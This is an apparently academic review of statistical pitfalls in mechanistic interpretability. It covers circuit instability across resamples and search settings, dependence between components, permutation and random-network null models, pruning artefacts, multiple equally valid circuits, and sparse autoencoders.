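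Circuits from single prompts vary a lot. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) ranked the heads of Pythia 410M by their effect on individual prompts from one copying task. In eight comparisons, two prompts shared between 2 and 10 of their top 16 heads. Two random sets of 16 from the model's 384 heads would share 0.7 on average.

### Circuits from resampled prompts

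A bootstrap resample is a set of prompts drawn at random, with replacement, from a dataset of the same size. It contains about 63% of the original prompts, some more than once. Méloux and colleagues drew 100 resamples and reran the whole EAP-IG search on each. They also ran the search on paraphrased prompts and, to test distribution shift, on new datasets from the same generators.

Overlap here is the Jaccard index, the number of edges two circuits share divided by the number that appear in at least one of them. Two circuits of equal size with a Jaccard index of 0.43 share about 60% of their edges. Circuit error is the proportion of prompts on which the circuit and the full network give different answers. The table lists the mean overlap, with the mean circuit error in brackets. In the agreement task, the model chooses a singular or plural verb to match a noun.

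| Task | Model | Bootstrap | New datasets | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | GPT-2 small | 0.67 (0.11) | 0.88 (0.03) | 0.89 (0.01) |
| IOI | Llama 3.2 1B | 0.39 (0.66) | 0.86 (0.15) | 0.88 (0.16) |
| IOI | Llama 3.2 1B Instruct | 0.34 (0.69) | 0.76 (0.22) | 0.74 (0.18) |
| Greater-than | Llama 3.2 1B | 0.42 (0.21) | 0.74 (0.24) | 0.64 (0.22) |
| Greater-than | Llama 3.2 1B Instruct | 0.33 (0.21) | 0.51 (0.18) | 0.85 (0.17) |
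| Agreement | GPT-2 small | 1.00 (0.08) | 1.00 (0.06) | – |
| Agreement | Llama 3.2 1B | 0.66 (0.80) | 0.80 (0.77) | – |
| Agreement | Llama 3.2 1B Instruct | 0.69 (0.75) | 0.77 (0.74) | – |

The published average circuit error is 0.44 for the bootstrap, 0.30 for new datasets and 0.15 for paraphrases. But the paraphrase average leaves out the agreement task, where the Llama circuits do worst. Over the five rows with all three conditions, the average errors are 0.38, 0.16 and 0.15, and the average overlaps are 0.43, 0.75 and 0.80. Paraphrasing therefore reduces faithfulness about as much as drawing new datasets does.

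Bootstrap resamples gave much less overlap than new datasets, which is odd. If all the samples have the same size, new samples from a generator should differ from one another about as much as resamples of one dataset do. The errors should also be similar, yet the error for IOI in Llama is 0.66 in one condition and 0.15 in the other. The conditions probably also differ in some other way, such as the number of prompts or the size of the circuits. Méloux and colleagues instead take the result as a sign that the general mechanism is more robust to changes of wording than to sampling noise.

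High overlap doesn't guarantee a good circuit. The Llama circuits for agreement overlap more than most but give a different answer from the network on at least 74% of prompts. The results for GPT-2 small are more informative, because its circuits reproduce most of the network's answers. For one task, every resample gave the same circuit, and for the other, the overlap was 0.67.

Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable if its mean overlap exceeds 0.8 over at least 100 bootstrap resamples. Only one of the eight rows meets this standard. But a fixed cutoff is harder for small circuits to reach. Replacing one edge lowers the overlap to 0.75 in a seven-edge circuit but only to 0.98 in a 100-edge circuit.

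### Changing the method or the intervention

The search settings mattered even more. Méloux and colleagues tried seven configurations on Llama 3.2 1B Instruct, varying the estimator, the way of averaging scores and the replacement activations. On the greater-than task, one configuration returned a circuit of 10 edges and another returned one of 28. The two circuits shared only three edges but had almost the same error, 0.20 and 0.19.

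The errors suggest that these are not two different explanations of equal quality, although they look like it. For IOI, the five configurations that took replacement activations from the related prompt returned circuits of 3, 6, 7, 9 and 12 edges, all with an error of 0.69. For greater-than, the corresponding five all had an error of 0.20. If the error hardly depends on which edges the circuit contains, an empty circuit may do as well. Scoring an empty circuit and random circuits of the same sizes would settle this.

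The choice of replacement also affects the error directly. Two of the IOI configurations returned the same six edges, but the error was 0.69 when the replacements were activations from the related prompt and 0.82 when they were averages computed separately for each position.

Méloux and colleagues varied several settings at once and collected 330 circuits for the greater-than task in GPT-2 small. Only 464 of the network's 32,491 edges appeared in any circuit, so the circuits all lay in a small part of the network, but they were much less consistent within it. Of those 464 edges, 94 appeared in at least 30% of the circuits, and the published list has only four that appeared in more than 80%.

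In a further experiment, the researchers replaced the related prompt with the original prompt and added random noise to its token embeddings, the input vectors that represent the tokens. They varied the noise amplitude from 0.01 to 5, and the overlap was most erratic near 0.2. Unlike bootstrap resampling, varying the amplitude changes what the experiment measures. An edge may matter for small disturbances but not for large ones, so more prompts wouldn't make the circuits found at different amplitudes agree.

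### Filtering out unstable edges

Nikankin and colleagues used the bootstrap to improve circuits. They computed EAP-IG scores on ten samples and found that 9.1% of edges changed sign between samples for IOI in GPT-2, and 6.5% for multiple-choice questions in Qwen 2.5. The sign matters because an edge with a positive score helps the task and one with a negative score hurts it. Their filter keeps an edge only if the interval

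$$\mu_e \pm 1.96\,\frac{\sigma_e}{\sqrt{\tau}}$$

lies entirely on one side of a threshold. Here $\mu_e$ and $\sigma_e$ are the mean and standard deviation of the edge's score over $\tau$ bootstrap resamples, and $\tau$ is 10.

This interval is too narrow for its purpose. The standard deviation $\sigma_e$ already estimates the uncertainty due to the choice of prompts. Dividing it by $\sqrt{\tau}$ leaves only the error from using ten resamples instead of infinitely many. By calculation, with a threshold of zero, an edge with no true average effect would survive the filter about 55% of the time instead of 5%. Using more resamples would raise that rate further.

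The effect on benchmark scores was mixed. The MIB benchmark uses CMD, which measures how far circuits are from matching the full network, and the circuit performance ratio (CPR), the area under the faithfulness curve. CPR is higher for circuits that do the task better, even when they outperform the full network. On the validation data, filtering alone improved CPR in all six combinations of model and task, for example from 2.93 to 3.19 for IOI in GPT-2. But it worsened CMD in four of the six, including an increase from 0.025 to 0.285 for IOI in Qwen, possibly because discarding edges leaves too few for the larger circuits to match the full network.

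For the final test, Nikankin and colleagues combined the filter with an optimiser that chooses all the edges jointly. On validation data, this combination had a higher CPR than the greedy baseline in five cases and tied in the sixth. On test data, its CPR was higher in four cases and lower in two. They had chosen the combination for its validation results, and selecting this way usually leads to some decline on new data.

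Bayat Makou and colleagues combined repeated searches more simply, by keeping the edges that most runs selected, which raised accuracy by about five percentage points. Each run used newly drawn words from the same frequency range. The overlap between runs fell from 0.79 in the smallest of five Pythia models to 0.39 in the largest. Yet edges selected for only one frequency range also improved accuracy on the other ranges, with 81% to 97% of the gain they produced on their own range. Low overlap can thus mean that several circuits fit equally well, rather than that the network uses a different mechanism for each set of words.

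Repeatability can also depend more on the search than on the network. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* reports an overlap of about 20% when only the random seed of the search changes. *Certified Circuits* (2026), whose method uses 1,000 random masks per run, reports an overlap above 0.95 between search seeds on the same trained network, even for its least stable image classes.

### Prompts, components and trained networks

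Researchers need new prompts to test a claim about one network, and new training runs to test a claim about networks trained the same way. Data from the components of one network can support only comparisons within that network, for example that heads which attend to the previous token matter more than other heads in their layer.

A network's components depend on one another because they come from the same training run and share a residual stream. Heads in the same layer receive the same input and tend to have effects of similar size.

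Components can also compensate for one another. Bayat Makou and colleagues cite earlier work on the "Hydra effect", in which backup heads contribute more after a researcher ablates an important head. A head's measured effect therefore depends on which other heads the network has.

The design effect expresses the cost of such dependence. If $n$ measurements have the same variance $\sigma^2$ and every pair has correlation $r$, the variance of their mean is

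$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\,\big[1 + (n-1)\,r\big]$$

The factor in brackets is the design effect. For 144 heads with an average correlation of 0.1, it is $1 + 143 \times 0.1 = 15.3$. The heads therefore carry as much information about the mean as $144/15.3$, or about 9, independent ones. Adding more heads with the same average correlation cannot raise this number above $1/r = 10$. At a nominal 5% level, a test of the mean that assumed the 144 heads were independent would reject a true null hypothesis 62% of the time.

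The correlation here is between heads across repeated training runs. If some runs happen to produce networks that rely more on attention and less on MLP blocks, all the head effects are larger in those networks. Within one network, this shared increase looks like a higher mean, and the 144 measurements give no way to tell that it would disappear in the next run.

Prompts may not be independent samples either. If 1,000 prompts come from 20 templates, 50 from each, and prompts with the same template have a correlation of 0.2, the design effect is 10.8 and the sample is equivalent to about 93 independent prompts. A bootstrap that resamples whole templates would account for this correlation, but an ordinary bootstrap of single prompts would not.

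### False positives in brain imaging

In *Cluster failure*, Eklund, Nichols and Knutsson (2016) measured how often brain imaging analyses give false positives when they make a wrong assumption about dependence between voxels. They analysed random groups drawn from 499 healthy people, who had been scanned at rest, as if the people had performed a task in the scanner. Since there was no task, a correct test would find an effect in 5% of analyses. Standard software packages' tests for clusters of neighbouring active voxels found one in up to 70%.

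The software modelled the correlation between neighbouring voxels as a bell-shaped curve over distance. Real correlations extended further than that, so large clusters arose by chance more often than the software calculated. A permutation test that shuffled whole images between two groups of people kept the false-positive rate close to 5%, because it preserved the real correlations whatever their shape.

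### Which labels a researcher may shuffle

To test whether a head responds differently to two types of prompt, a researcher can shuffle the prompt-type labels while keeping the activations of all 144 heads on each prompt together. This preserves the dependence between heads, so the test doesn't need to assume they are independent. The prompts must still be exchangeable, so if they come in matched pairs, the researcher should swap labels only within a pair.

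Shuffling labels among heads requires the heads to be exchangeable, but not independent. Jointly normal heads with the same mean and variance are exchangeable if every pair has the same correlation. A shift common to all the heads cancels in a comparison between two groups of heads. The design effect of 15.3 therefore applies to the mean of all heads, not to a difference between groups.

Exchangeability fails when heads in the same layer are more alike than heads in different layers. Suppose heads within a layer have a correlation of 0.3, heads in different layers are uncorrelated, and no layer differs from the others on average. If a researcher compares the 12 heads of one layer with the other 132 by shuffling labels across the whole network, the calculated chance of a significant difference at the 5% level is about 35%. The shuffles break up the layers, so they understate how much a layer's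 mean varies by chance.

Restricted permutation shuffles labels only within each layer. The architecture gives some justification for this, because a head's position within its layer is arbitrary in a standard transformer (Trott, 2025, *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*). Before training, the heads of a layer are interchangeable, so head 1 in layer 3 is no more likely than head 7 in that layer to take on a given function. Layer-matched random controls rely on the same idea.

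The method can't test a claim about whole layers, because shuffling labels within a layer changes nothing when every head there has the same label. There may also be too few possible arrangements to produce a small p-value. If the claim concerns one head in a layer of 12, the smallest possible p-value is 1/12, or 0.083. With one head in each of two such layers, it is 1/144.

Heads in the same layer can still differ in ways that affect the result, such as output size. Shuffling within groups matched for both layer and output size would control for size as well, but it would leave even fewer possible arrangements.

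### Training the network again

To support a claim about networks trained in a certain way, the researcher has to train several of them with different random seeds. The seed sets the initial weights and usually the order of the data. Head numbers are arbitrary, so heads with the same number in different networks need not correspond. The researcher can run the complete search separately in each network, measure the result on held-out prompts against controls from that network, and record one number per network. These numbers are independent if the seeds are, so an ordinary significance test applies to them.

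Xu trained a 51-million-parameter model six times on simple stories that included a code word for the model to recall later. All six networks learned the task, but each used different heads. In one network, removing four heads in layer 0 lowered accuracy from about 96% to 20%, while removing four random heads from the same layer had no effect. The finding about those four heads applies to only one network, while the broader claim that some small group of heads carries out recall has a sample size of six. Even if all six networks had passed a test of that broader claim, the 95% lower confidence bound on the share of networks for which it holds would be 61%.

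In *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026) compared attention heads across networks trained from different random seeds. They covered 26 architectures, with 50 networks for each smaller architecture and five for each one the size of GPT-2 small. They matched each head to the head with the most similar attention pattern in the same layer of another network, then averaged the similarities over networks. In one eight-layer model, the average was about 1.0 in layer 1 but 0.70 in layer 5. Middle layers were generally the least stable. Adding weight decay, which shrinks the weights during training, made heads more stable with almost no change in performance.

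Each head is scored by its best match among all the heads in the layer, and the best of eight or 16 similarities is high even for unrelated heads. A similarity of 0.70 therefore doesn't mean that 70% of heads recur. Bali and colleagues found slightly higher similarities when they allowed matches from any layer, which they attribute to the larger pool of candidates. A null model would need to choose the best match from the same number of heads with no special relation to the original.

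The residual stream was more stable than the heads that write to it. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) similarly argues that learned features in two networks may match only after a rotation of their activation spaces, so comparing raw weights would exaggerate the difference between the networks.

The timing of a head's development may generalise better than its location. Trott followed heads that attend to the previous token in nine seeds of each of four Pythia models. Strong attention to the previous token appeared after about 1,000 training steps, or 2 billion tokens, at every model size. The layer where it appeared varied considerably more. Trott measured attention patterns but did not ablate the heads, so the results do not show what the heads contribute to the output.

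The circuit a network learns can depend on the seed. In *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks* (2026), researchers trained several thousand tiny transformers, with three layers of one head each, on a task that three circuits could solve. After training, they kept one circuit at a time and recorded which gave the lowest loss. The experiment took a few hours on eight graphics cards, partly because they restricted training to seven adjustable quantities. A study of only one such network could identify its circuit correctly but could not show how often training produces that circuit.

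Retraining ordinary language models is expensive, but some retrained models are already available. *PolyPythias* (2025) released 45 additional training runs of the Pythia models, giving ten seeds at each of five sizes. If a circuit search passed its test in all ten networks of one size, we could conclude with 95% confidence that at least 74% of such networks have the circuit.

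## Circuits found in networks with random weights

Retraining a network with a new seed shows whether a circuit recurs, but running the search on a network with random weights shows whether the search returns a circuit even without training. A 2009 brain-scan study served the same purpose by showing photographs to a dead salmon, since any apparent response had to come from the analysis.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* uses the term "dead salmon" for any complete analysis that returns an explanation from a system without the relevant mechanism. For a trained network, the obvious system to use for this check is the same architecture with random weights. Correcting for multiple tests was enough for the salmon, but it doesn't always help here, because a random network can give results that are far better than guessing and hold up on new data.

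### Running the whole search on random networks

The proposed test has five steps.

1. Run the method on the trained network and record how well the resulting explanation fits, $T_{\text{obs}}$.
2. Replace the network's weights with random ones, keeping the architecture.
3. Run the entire method again on the random network and record how well the new explanation fits that network, $T_{\text{null}}$.
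4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with new random weights until there are $B$ null results.
5. Compute the Monte Carlo p-value by comparing $T_{\text{obs}}$ with the $B$ null results.

Step 3 makes this a repeated-search null, unlike Shi and colleagues' comparison with random circuits. Each null score is the best the method can find in an untrained network, so a stronger optimiser raises the null scores as well as the trained network's score.

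The outcome depends on how the researcher measures fit. On the IOI task, an untrained network has no systematic preference for "Mary" over "John". If fit means performance on the task, most circuits in such a network will score badly. Faithfulness instead compares each circuit with its own full network. If the untrained network's score is close to zero on most prompts, a nearly empty circuit can match it, so circuits in random networks may score very well. Expressing faithfulness as a percentage doesn't solve this, because of the instability that Wu and Barez found. The researcher should therefore choose the measure before running the test.

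### How the baseline changes the result for probes

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* demonstrates the test on probes, which are simple models trained to predict a property of a text from a network's activations.

In the first experiment, probes predicted whether a film review was positive from the average activations in each layer of BERT. The probes did much better than guessing at every layer, but so did probes on 100 copies of BERT with random weights. The trained network's advantage over these copies grew in the later layers but was not significant in any layer. An untrained network still gives each word its own vector, so the average reflects which words the review contains, and a probe can learn that "terrible" usually means a bad review.

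In the second experiment, probes predicted each word's part of speech. Only probes on BERT's middle layers did significantly better than probes on the random networks, and their advantage was much smaller than their advantage over always guessing the most common class. The other layers may still contain the information, but a probe can get much of it from the word vectors even after they pass through random layers. With 12 layers to test, a Bonferroni correction would require at least 239 random networks for any single layer to reach significance, so 100 are too few to support a claim about the best layer.

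The third experiment used a probe to predict the latitude and longitude of places from their names in Pythia 160M. The null networks kept the trained token embeddings but had random weights in all the transformer blocks. The embeddings alone gave an $R^2$ (the share of the variation that the probe explains) of about 0.45, and it was still about 0.38 after the random blocks. The trained blocks did only slightly better than the random ones, but the effect of training was clear because the random networks varied so little that the gap in the final layers was about 25 standard deviations.

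### Pruning can create an ability

Unlike a probe, which leaves the network unchanged, a circuit search chooses which parts to delete, and that choice can create a behaviour that the full network lacks. Ramanujan and colleagues showed this in 2020 with untrained image classifiers. They gave every connection a score, kept only the connections with the highest scores, and used gradient descent to improve the scores while leaving the random weights fixed. In a large random network, they found a subnetwork that classified ImageNet photographs about as well as a smaller network trained normally.

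Suppose a signal can reach a neuron by 20 routes, and each route multiplies it by a random number between −1 and 1. If some routes are deleted, the signal is multiplied by the sum of the remaining numbers. There are about a million subsets of 20 routes, and for any particular target between −1 and 1, at least one subset will usually have a sum within 0.00001 of it. With enough spare connections, a search can therefore imitate trained weights by deleting connections, without changing the remaining weights.

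The subnetwork really does classify photographs, but the full random network doesn't. As an explanation of the full network, the subnetwork is wrong.

### Circuits in weight-sparse transformers

*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, November 2025) describes small language models that OpenAI trained on Python code with most weights forced to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero, so each neuron has few connections and should be easier to understand.

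They searched for circuits on 20 tasks in which the model chooses between two possible next tokens, such as a single or double quotation mark to close a string. The search uses gradient descent to learn which nodes to delete, minimizing both the loss on the task and the size of the circuit. Each deleted node's activation is fixed at its average. Like the method of Ramanujan and colleagues, the search rewards performance on the task, not agreement with the full network.

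Gao and colleagues found that, at the same task loss, the circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary model of similar overall ability. The circuit for closing a string has 12 nodes and nine edges. Deleting a circuit's few nodes severely damaged the full model's performance on the task.

The best evidence that these circuits are faithful is a correct prediction about inputs not used in the search. One circuit decides whether to close a list with one bracket or two by averaging an "open bracket" signal over all the tokens so far. If the full model does the same, a long list should dilute the average and make the model close a nested list with one bracket instead of two. The full model did make this mistake on long lists. A circuit that the search had assembled from parts the full model doesn't use for this task would be unlikely to predict this error.

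A 2026 replication on models trained on simple stories confirmed that sparse models usually have smaller circuits but cast doubt on the pruning method. The most direct test used a nonsense task in which the correct answer to a prompt such as "when Leo went home," was "is" for a male name and "when" for a female one. Pruning found a circuit of about 30 nodes that gave the correct answer more than 95% of the time. The real version of the task, predicting "he" or "she", needed about ten nodes.

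The nonsense task serves as a null model, with circuit size as the score. The real circuit is smaller, which is some evidence that the model contains a mechanism for pronouns. But a significance test would need at least 19 nonsense tasks, not one. Comparing the nonsense circuit with the full model would also rule it out, since the full model doesn't give those answers. That comparison is less useful for a real task, where the circuit and the model can give the same answer for different reasons.

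Other experiments in the replication found such differences. In one pronoun circuit, the remaining attention head spread its attention evenly over the prompt, while the same head in the full model attended strongly to the name. In another circuit, a node distinguished questions from statements after pruning, but not in the original model.

The circuits could also generalise differently from the model. On prompts such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged", the model should continue with "him". All the prompts in the search named one male and one female person, so they couldn't distinguish circuits that matched the first person's gender from circuits that chose the opposite of the second person's, and the search could return either. The researcher ran the pruning 100 times with different random seeds, and 77 runs reached the required loss. Many of the resulting circuits almost always failed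 when both people had the same gender, although the full model gave the right answer an average probability of 81% on such prompts.

The replication replaced deleted nodes with zero, because this usually gave smaller circuits than the averages that Gao and colleagues used. The researcher later suspected that averages would have given more faithful circuits but would have needed about 100 more nodes, even for the pronoun task. The results are therefore evidence against a particular way of pruning, not against training sparse models.

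A normalisation step explains part of the problem. Before computing the logits, the model rescales the residual stream to a standard size. Pruning removes most contributions to the stream, so rescaling amplifies the few that remain, and a small push toward the right answer becomes a large one. Using the full model's scaling factors in the pruned model prevents this amplification. Circuits then had to be much larger to reach the same loss, but they didn't reliably generalise better.

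In the discussion that followed, one commenter described similar results from pruning other kinds of computational graph. When there are many nodes to choose from, a search can delete nodes whose effects cancel in a way that produces the right answer. The commenter suggested testing a circuit by deleting subsets of the nodes outside it, chosen either at random or by an adversary trying to do the most damage. A faithful circuit should keep working whichever of these nodes are deleted. The adversary needs some restrictions, since it could otherwise break even a faithful circuit by exploiting noise.

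Another commenter questioned the comparison with random networks, arguing that we can still learn from the design of real tools even if a long enough search through random objects turns up a working one. That is correct, and it is the reason for a null model. A search that can succeed on a random network may still find a real circuit in a trained one, but its success alone is not evidence of one. The commenter also suggested that the random-network results were just the lottery ticket hypothesis, but conceded that they were not. In that hypothesis, researchers train the subnetwork after selecting it, whereas the subnetworks found in random networks work without training.

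### Aligning an algorithm with a random network

Causal abstraction begins with a proposed algorithm and searches the network for the algorithm's variables. Suppose a network is given two pairs of objects and must answer yes if both pairs match or neither does, and no otherwise. A natural algorithm checks whether the left pair matches, checks whether the right pair matches, and compares the two answers. If the network uses this algorithm, its activations should contain both intermediate answers.

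Researchers test this with interchange interventions, which *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) defines. The researcher runs the network on one input, but replaces the activations that supposedly encode whether the left pair matches with those from a second input. If both pairs match in the first input and the left pair doesn't match in the second, the output should change from "yes" to "no". The interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps after which the network gives the output the algorithm predicts.

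The variables may not correspond to individual neurons, so the researcher first transforms the activations with a reversible function called an alignment map. Gradient descent adjusts the map until the swaps have the predicted effect. Most studies allow only linear maps, but *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) used small neural networks as more flexible maps.

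On the matching task, the most flexible map reached over 80% accuracy in an untrained network, compared with about 50% for guessing. With linear maps, the intermediate answers were much harder to find in the third layer than in the first. This apparent difference between layers disappeared with flexible maps, which had close to perfect accuracy in every layer.

The results for language models were more extreme. Sutter and colleagues used the IOI task and an algorithm with one intermediate variable, the order in which the two names appear. In Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million parameters, a flexible map gave near-perfect accuracy even when the weights were random. The two smallest models never learned the task, and they aligned less well after training than before. If the random-network test used these maps, the null results would match or exceed the real ones, and the p-value would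 be close to 1.

The accuracy was measured on held-out data, so the map is not just memorising its training examples. An untrained transformer almost always gives different inputs different activations, so the activations still contain all the information in the prompt. A flexible map can compute the order of the names from them and change them to produce the right answer, in which case the map performs the computation that the researcher attributes to the network.

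Linear maps reached near-perfect alignment only in the fully trained 410-million-parameter model, and their accuracy rose roughly in step with the model's own performance. A search restricted to linear maps could therefore pass the random-network test. But this restriction assumes that the network stores information linearly, and there is evidence that some networks store certain concepts nonlinearly.

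Sutter and colleagues also prove that any algorithm for a task can be perfectly aligned with any network that performs it, if the maps are unrestricted. The proof assumes, among other things, that no layer loses information about the input and that every output is possible from every layer. It also assumes that the network solves the task, so it doesn't cover the untrained networks in the experiments. It shows only that a perfect map exists, not that a researcher could learn one from limited data or that the learned map would work on new inputs.

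### What each null model rules out

Full randomisation is only one possible null model. Each null model in the table keeps different properties of the trained network, so beating it rules out a different explanation for a good fit.

| Null model | What it keeps | Explanation ruled out by a significant result |
|---|---|---|
| All weights redrawn | Architecture and inputs | The search can do as well without any training |
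| Blocks redrawn, embeddings kept | Also the trained token vectors | The token vectors alone are enough |
| One block redrawn | All the other trained weights | The result doesn't depend on what that block learned |
| Activations rotated at random | Distances and angles between activations | Any other set of axes would do as well as the neurons |
| Partly trained network | What the network learned up to that point | The structure was already there earlier in training |
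| Labels shuffled | The whole trained network and the inputs | The search can fit arbitrary labels equally well |

Testing a probe against shuffled labels can lead to the opposite conclusion from testing it against random weights. The film-review probes did much better than guessing even when the network's weights were random, so they would probably also beat probes trained on shuffled labels. Shuffling destroys the relationship between a review's words and its label, which redrawing the weights preserves. A researcher who tested only against shuffled labels could conclude that the network had learned about sentiment when the information was already in the words.

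Redrawing the weights also changes their sizes. Training often makes some weights much larger than they were at the start, so a trained network may differ from random ones for that reason alone. Shuffling the trained weights, as in the clustering tests, keeps their sizes.

When a researcher redraws the weights of a single block, the later blocks receive inputs unlike any they received in training. A worse fit may reflect this general disruption, as with zero ablation, rather than the loss of something specific to that block. Redrawing other blocks of the same type, one at a time, would show how much disruption to expect.

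Rotation is useful only for claims about individual neurons or other fixed axes. Many linear probes, including those with the usual penalty on squared weights, give the same predictions after a rotation because their weights can rotate to match. The p-value is then always 1, as it is when shuffling the names of attention heads.

If partly trained networks serve as the null, a valid test needs the same checkpoint from several training runs, because checkpoints from a single run are not independent draws. An early checkpoint can also be easier to beat than an untrained network. In the 410-million-parameter model, the accuracy of one of the flexible maps dipped noticeably after 1,000 training steps. Sutter and colleagues suggest that the model was mainly predicting common words at that stage and largely ignoring the context.

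### Are random networks too easy to beat?

Training changes almost everything about a network, so a significant difference from random networks may seem uninformative. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* itself calls correcting these artefacts "a low bar".

The objection is strongest when the search is weak and the score is performance on the task. No set of five attention heads in an untrained model is likely to affect IOI performance much, because the model can't do the task. In a trained model, even an unremarkable set of early heads could score higher than the best set from every random network. The p-value would then be as low as the number of draws allows, but it would show only that the trained network can do the task and the random ones can't.

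But several of the tests above were hard to pass. Trained BERT did not score higher than its random copies on sentiment, and flexible alignment maps did at least as well on untrained language models as on trained ones. Ramanujan and colleagues found accurate classifiers in random networks even though they scored candidates by performance on the task. Random networks are hard to outperform when the search is flexible enough to supply the ability they lack, which is also when a researcher most needs a null model.

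Failing the test is more informative than passing it. If the method does equally well on random networks, its result is not evidence that training produced the structure. If it does better on the trained network, that network contains something the random ones lack, but this may be a general property of trained networks rather than the proposed circuit.

A stricter null model would be a network that had been through similar training without learning the behaviour. The clustering studies used something like this, networks trained on random images and labels. For a language model, the researcher could remove every example of the behaviour from the training text, but each null draw would require a new training run, and the behaviour might still emerge from related examples. For probes and other methods that don't change the network, randomising a few blocks or rotating one layer takes no more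 compute than running the model once. A circuit search takes more because the researcher has to repeat it on every null network.

### Several circuits can fit equally well

A circuit that beats every null model may still be one of many that explain the behaviour equally well. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* illustrates this with a network that has one input, $X$, which is 0 or 1. Two internal nodes, $A$ and $B$, each copy the input, and the output is

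$$Y = A \lor B$$

which is 1 if at least one of them is 1. The output always equals the input. There are four possible circuits: neither node, $A$ alone, $B$ alone, or both. The researcher evaluates each by setting the nodes outside it to 0.

The output still equals $X$ with only $A$ or only $B$, so both one-node circuits are perfectly faithful, as is the circuit with both nodes. The empty circuit always outputs 0, which is wrong whenever $X$ is 1, so it is the only circuit that faithfulness rules out.

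Preferring the smallest circuit leaves $A$ and $B$ tied. Swapping their names leaves the network unchanged, so no rule that treats them alike can choose between them. Preferring the smallest circuit also discards the circuit with both nodes, which is the only one that describes the whole network.

An intervention can distinguish these circuits. If the researcher sets $A$ to 1 while the input is 0, the network outputs 1, but the circuit with only $B$ predicts 0 because it leaves $A$ out. Setting $B$ to 1 refutes the circuit with only $A$ in the same way. The circuit with both nodes predicts the right output in both cases. When some circuit reproduces every output exactly, adding interventions can only reduce the number of circuits that fit. But in a large network, nobody knows in advance which interventions will separate the alternatives, and two routes may be interchangeable on some inputs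 but not on others.

Real trained networks can have far more alternatives. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks small enough to check every circuit. One had two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each and one output. It computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one input is 1. They ran each circuit as a separate network and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly.

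They then tried to explain each circuit as a set of logic gates, with one gate per neuron. A circuit had about 536 valid explanations on average, and there were 45,543 across all the circuits. There are so many partly because the researcher must decide which activations count as 0 and which as 1. In another of their networks, one neuron could be an OR gate with a cutoff of 0.777, or a gate for "the first input but not the second" with a cutoff of 0.987.

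The network's 18 connections can form 262,144 different sets, so perfect circuits are probably a small minority. Many of the 85 could therefore pass a comparison with random circuits, and the test would give no reason to prefer one over another.

Starting with an algorithm didn't solve the problem either. Méloux and colleagues took two algorithms for XOR and found 159 ways to match the algorithms' steps to the network's neurons with perfect interchange intervention accuracy. Each algorithm had at least one perfect match.

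As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit explanations rose from 38 to 910,000. No network had exactly one explanation. These counts are underestimates, because the researchers tested only circuits that left out more than 30% of the network's parts. Training a network to compute several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, but only up to about four gates.

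They also trained a larger network to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones. Its last few layers, with three neurons each and a single output, contained 3,209 valid circuits. If the earlier layers contain one valid circuit, it can be combined with any of these, so the whole network has at least 3,209.

Méloux and colleagues also found multiple explanations in networks with random weights that happened to compute a logic gate, although they give no counts. Unlike the networks in the other results on random weights, these networks did compute the gate, so a circuit for it was not a false discovery. The result shows that an untrained network can have many valid circuits, but it doesn't measure how often a search finds a circuit for a behaviour that the network lacks.

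When several circuits fit equally well, researchers should report all of them, or at least state that others exist. Listing every circuit is impossible in a large network, but researchers can partly check for others by deleting the circuit they found and rerunning the search on the rest, as *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* did. This can reveal a second circuit that shares no parts with the first, but it can't reveal circuits that overlap with the first, and there may be many of those.

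## Sparse-autoencoder features compared with random baselines

Besides choosing components from a network's own heads and neurons, researchers can train a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to find new components in the first network's activations. Training returns a full set of components whatever the activations contain, so these results need a null model as much as circuits do.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

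A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. According to the superposition hypothesis, this happens because a network represents more features than it has neurons, giving each feature its own direction in the space of activations. An activation vector would then be a sum of a few feature directions. A sparse autoencoder tries to recover the directions from many such sums:

$$z = f(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat x = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

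The encoder turns an activation vector $x$ into a longer list $z$, whose entries are called latents. The function $f$ leaves most latents at zero. Each latent has a direction, which is a column of $W_{\text{dec}}$, and the decoder rebuilds $x$ as a weighted sum of the directions of the active latents. The full set of directions is called a dictionary. The original training method minimises

$$\|x - \hat x\|_2^2 + \lambda\,\|z\|_1$$

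where the first term is the reconstruction error and the second penalises the total activation of the latents. Newer types control sparsity differently. TopK keeps only the $k$ most active latents for each token, BatchTopK sets the limit for a whole batch of tokens, and JumpReLU learns a threshold for each latent.

This training is a search over components. With 2,304 dimensions and 32 latents per dimension, the decoder alone has about 170 million adjustable numbers. The search rewards accurate and sparse reconstruction, whether or not the network uses the resulting directions. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) point out in *SAEBench* that an infinitely wide dictionary with one active latent per input could reconstruct everything perfectly without explaining anything. Researchers often then do a second search, looking through tens of thousands of latents for the one that best matches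 a concept.

### Automatic interpretability scores

Nobody can read the activating text for every latent, so researchers use language models to describe and score the latents. In SAEBench, a model sees passages with the activating tokens marked and writes a short description of what they have in common. A judge model then uses the description to predict which of 14 new, unmarked passages activate the latent. Four of these passages are chosen for their activations and ten are random. The score is the judge's accuracy. If none of the random passages activates the latent, a judge that always answers "no" scores 71%.

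In another method, called fuzzing, the judge sees passages with marked tokens and has to tell which passages are marked correctly. Both methods measure how well a description predicts when a latent is active. A latent that responds to a single word can score very well.

### Dictionaries trained on random transformers

Researchers have used two kinds of null model for these dictionaries. Some researchers randomise the transformer and train the dictionary as usual, to test whether a metric detects anything the transformer learned. Others keep the trained transformer and randomise part of the dictionary, to test whether training the dictionary adds anything.

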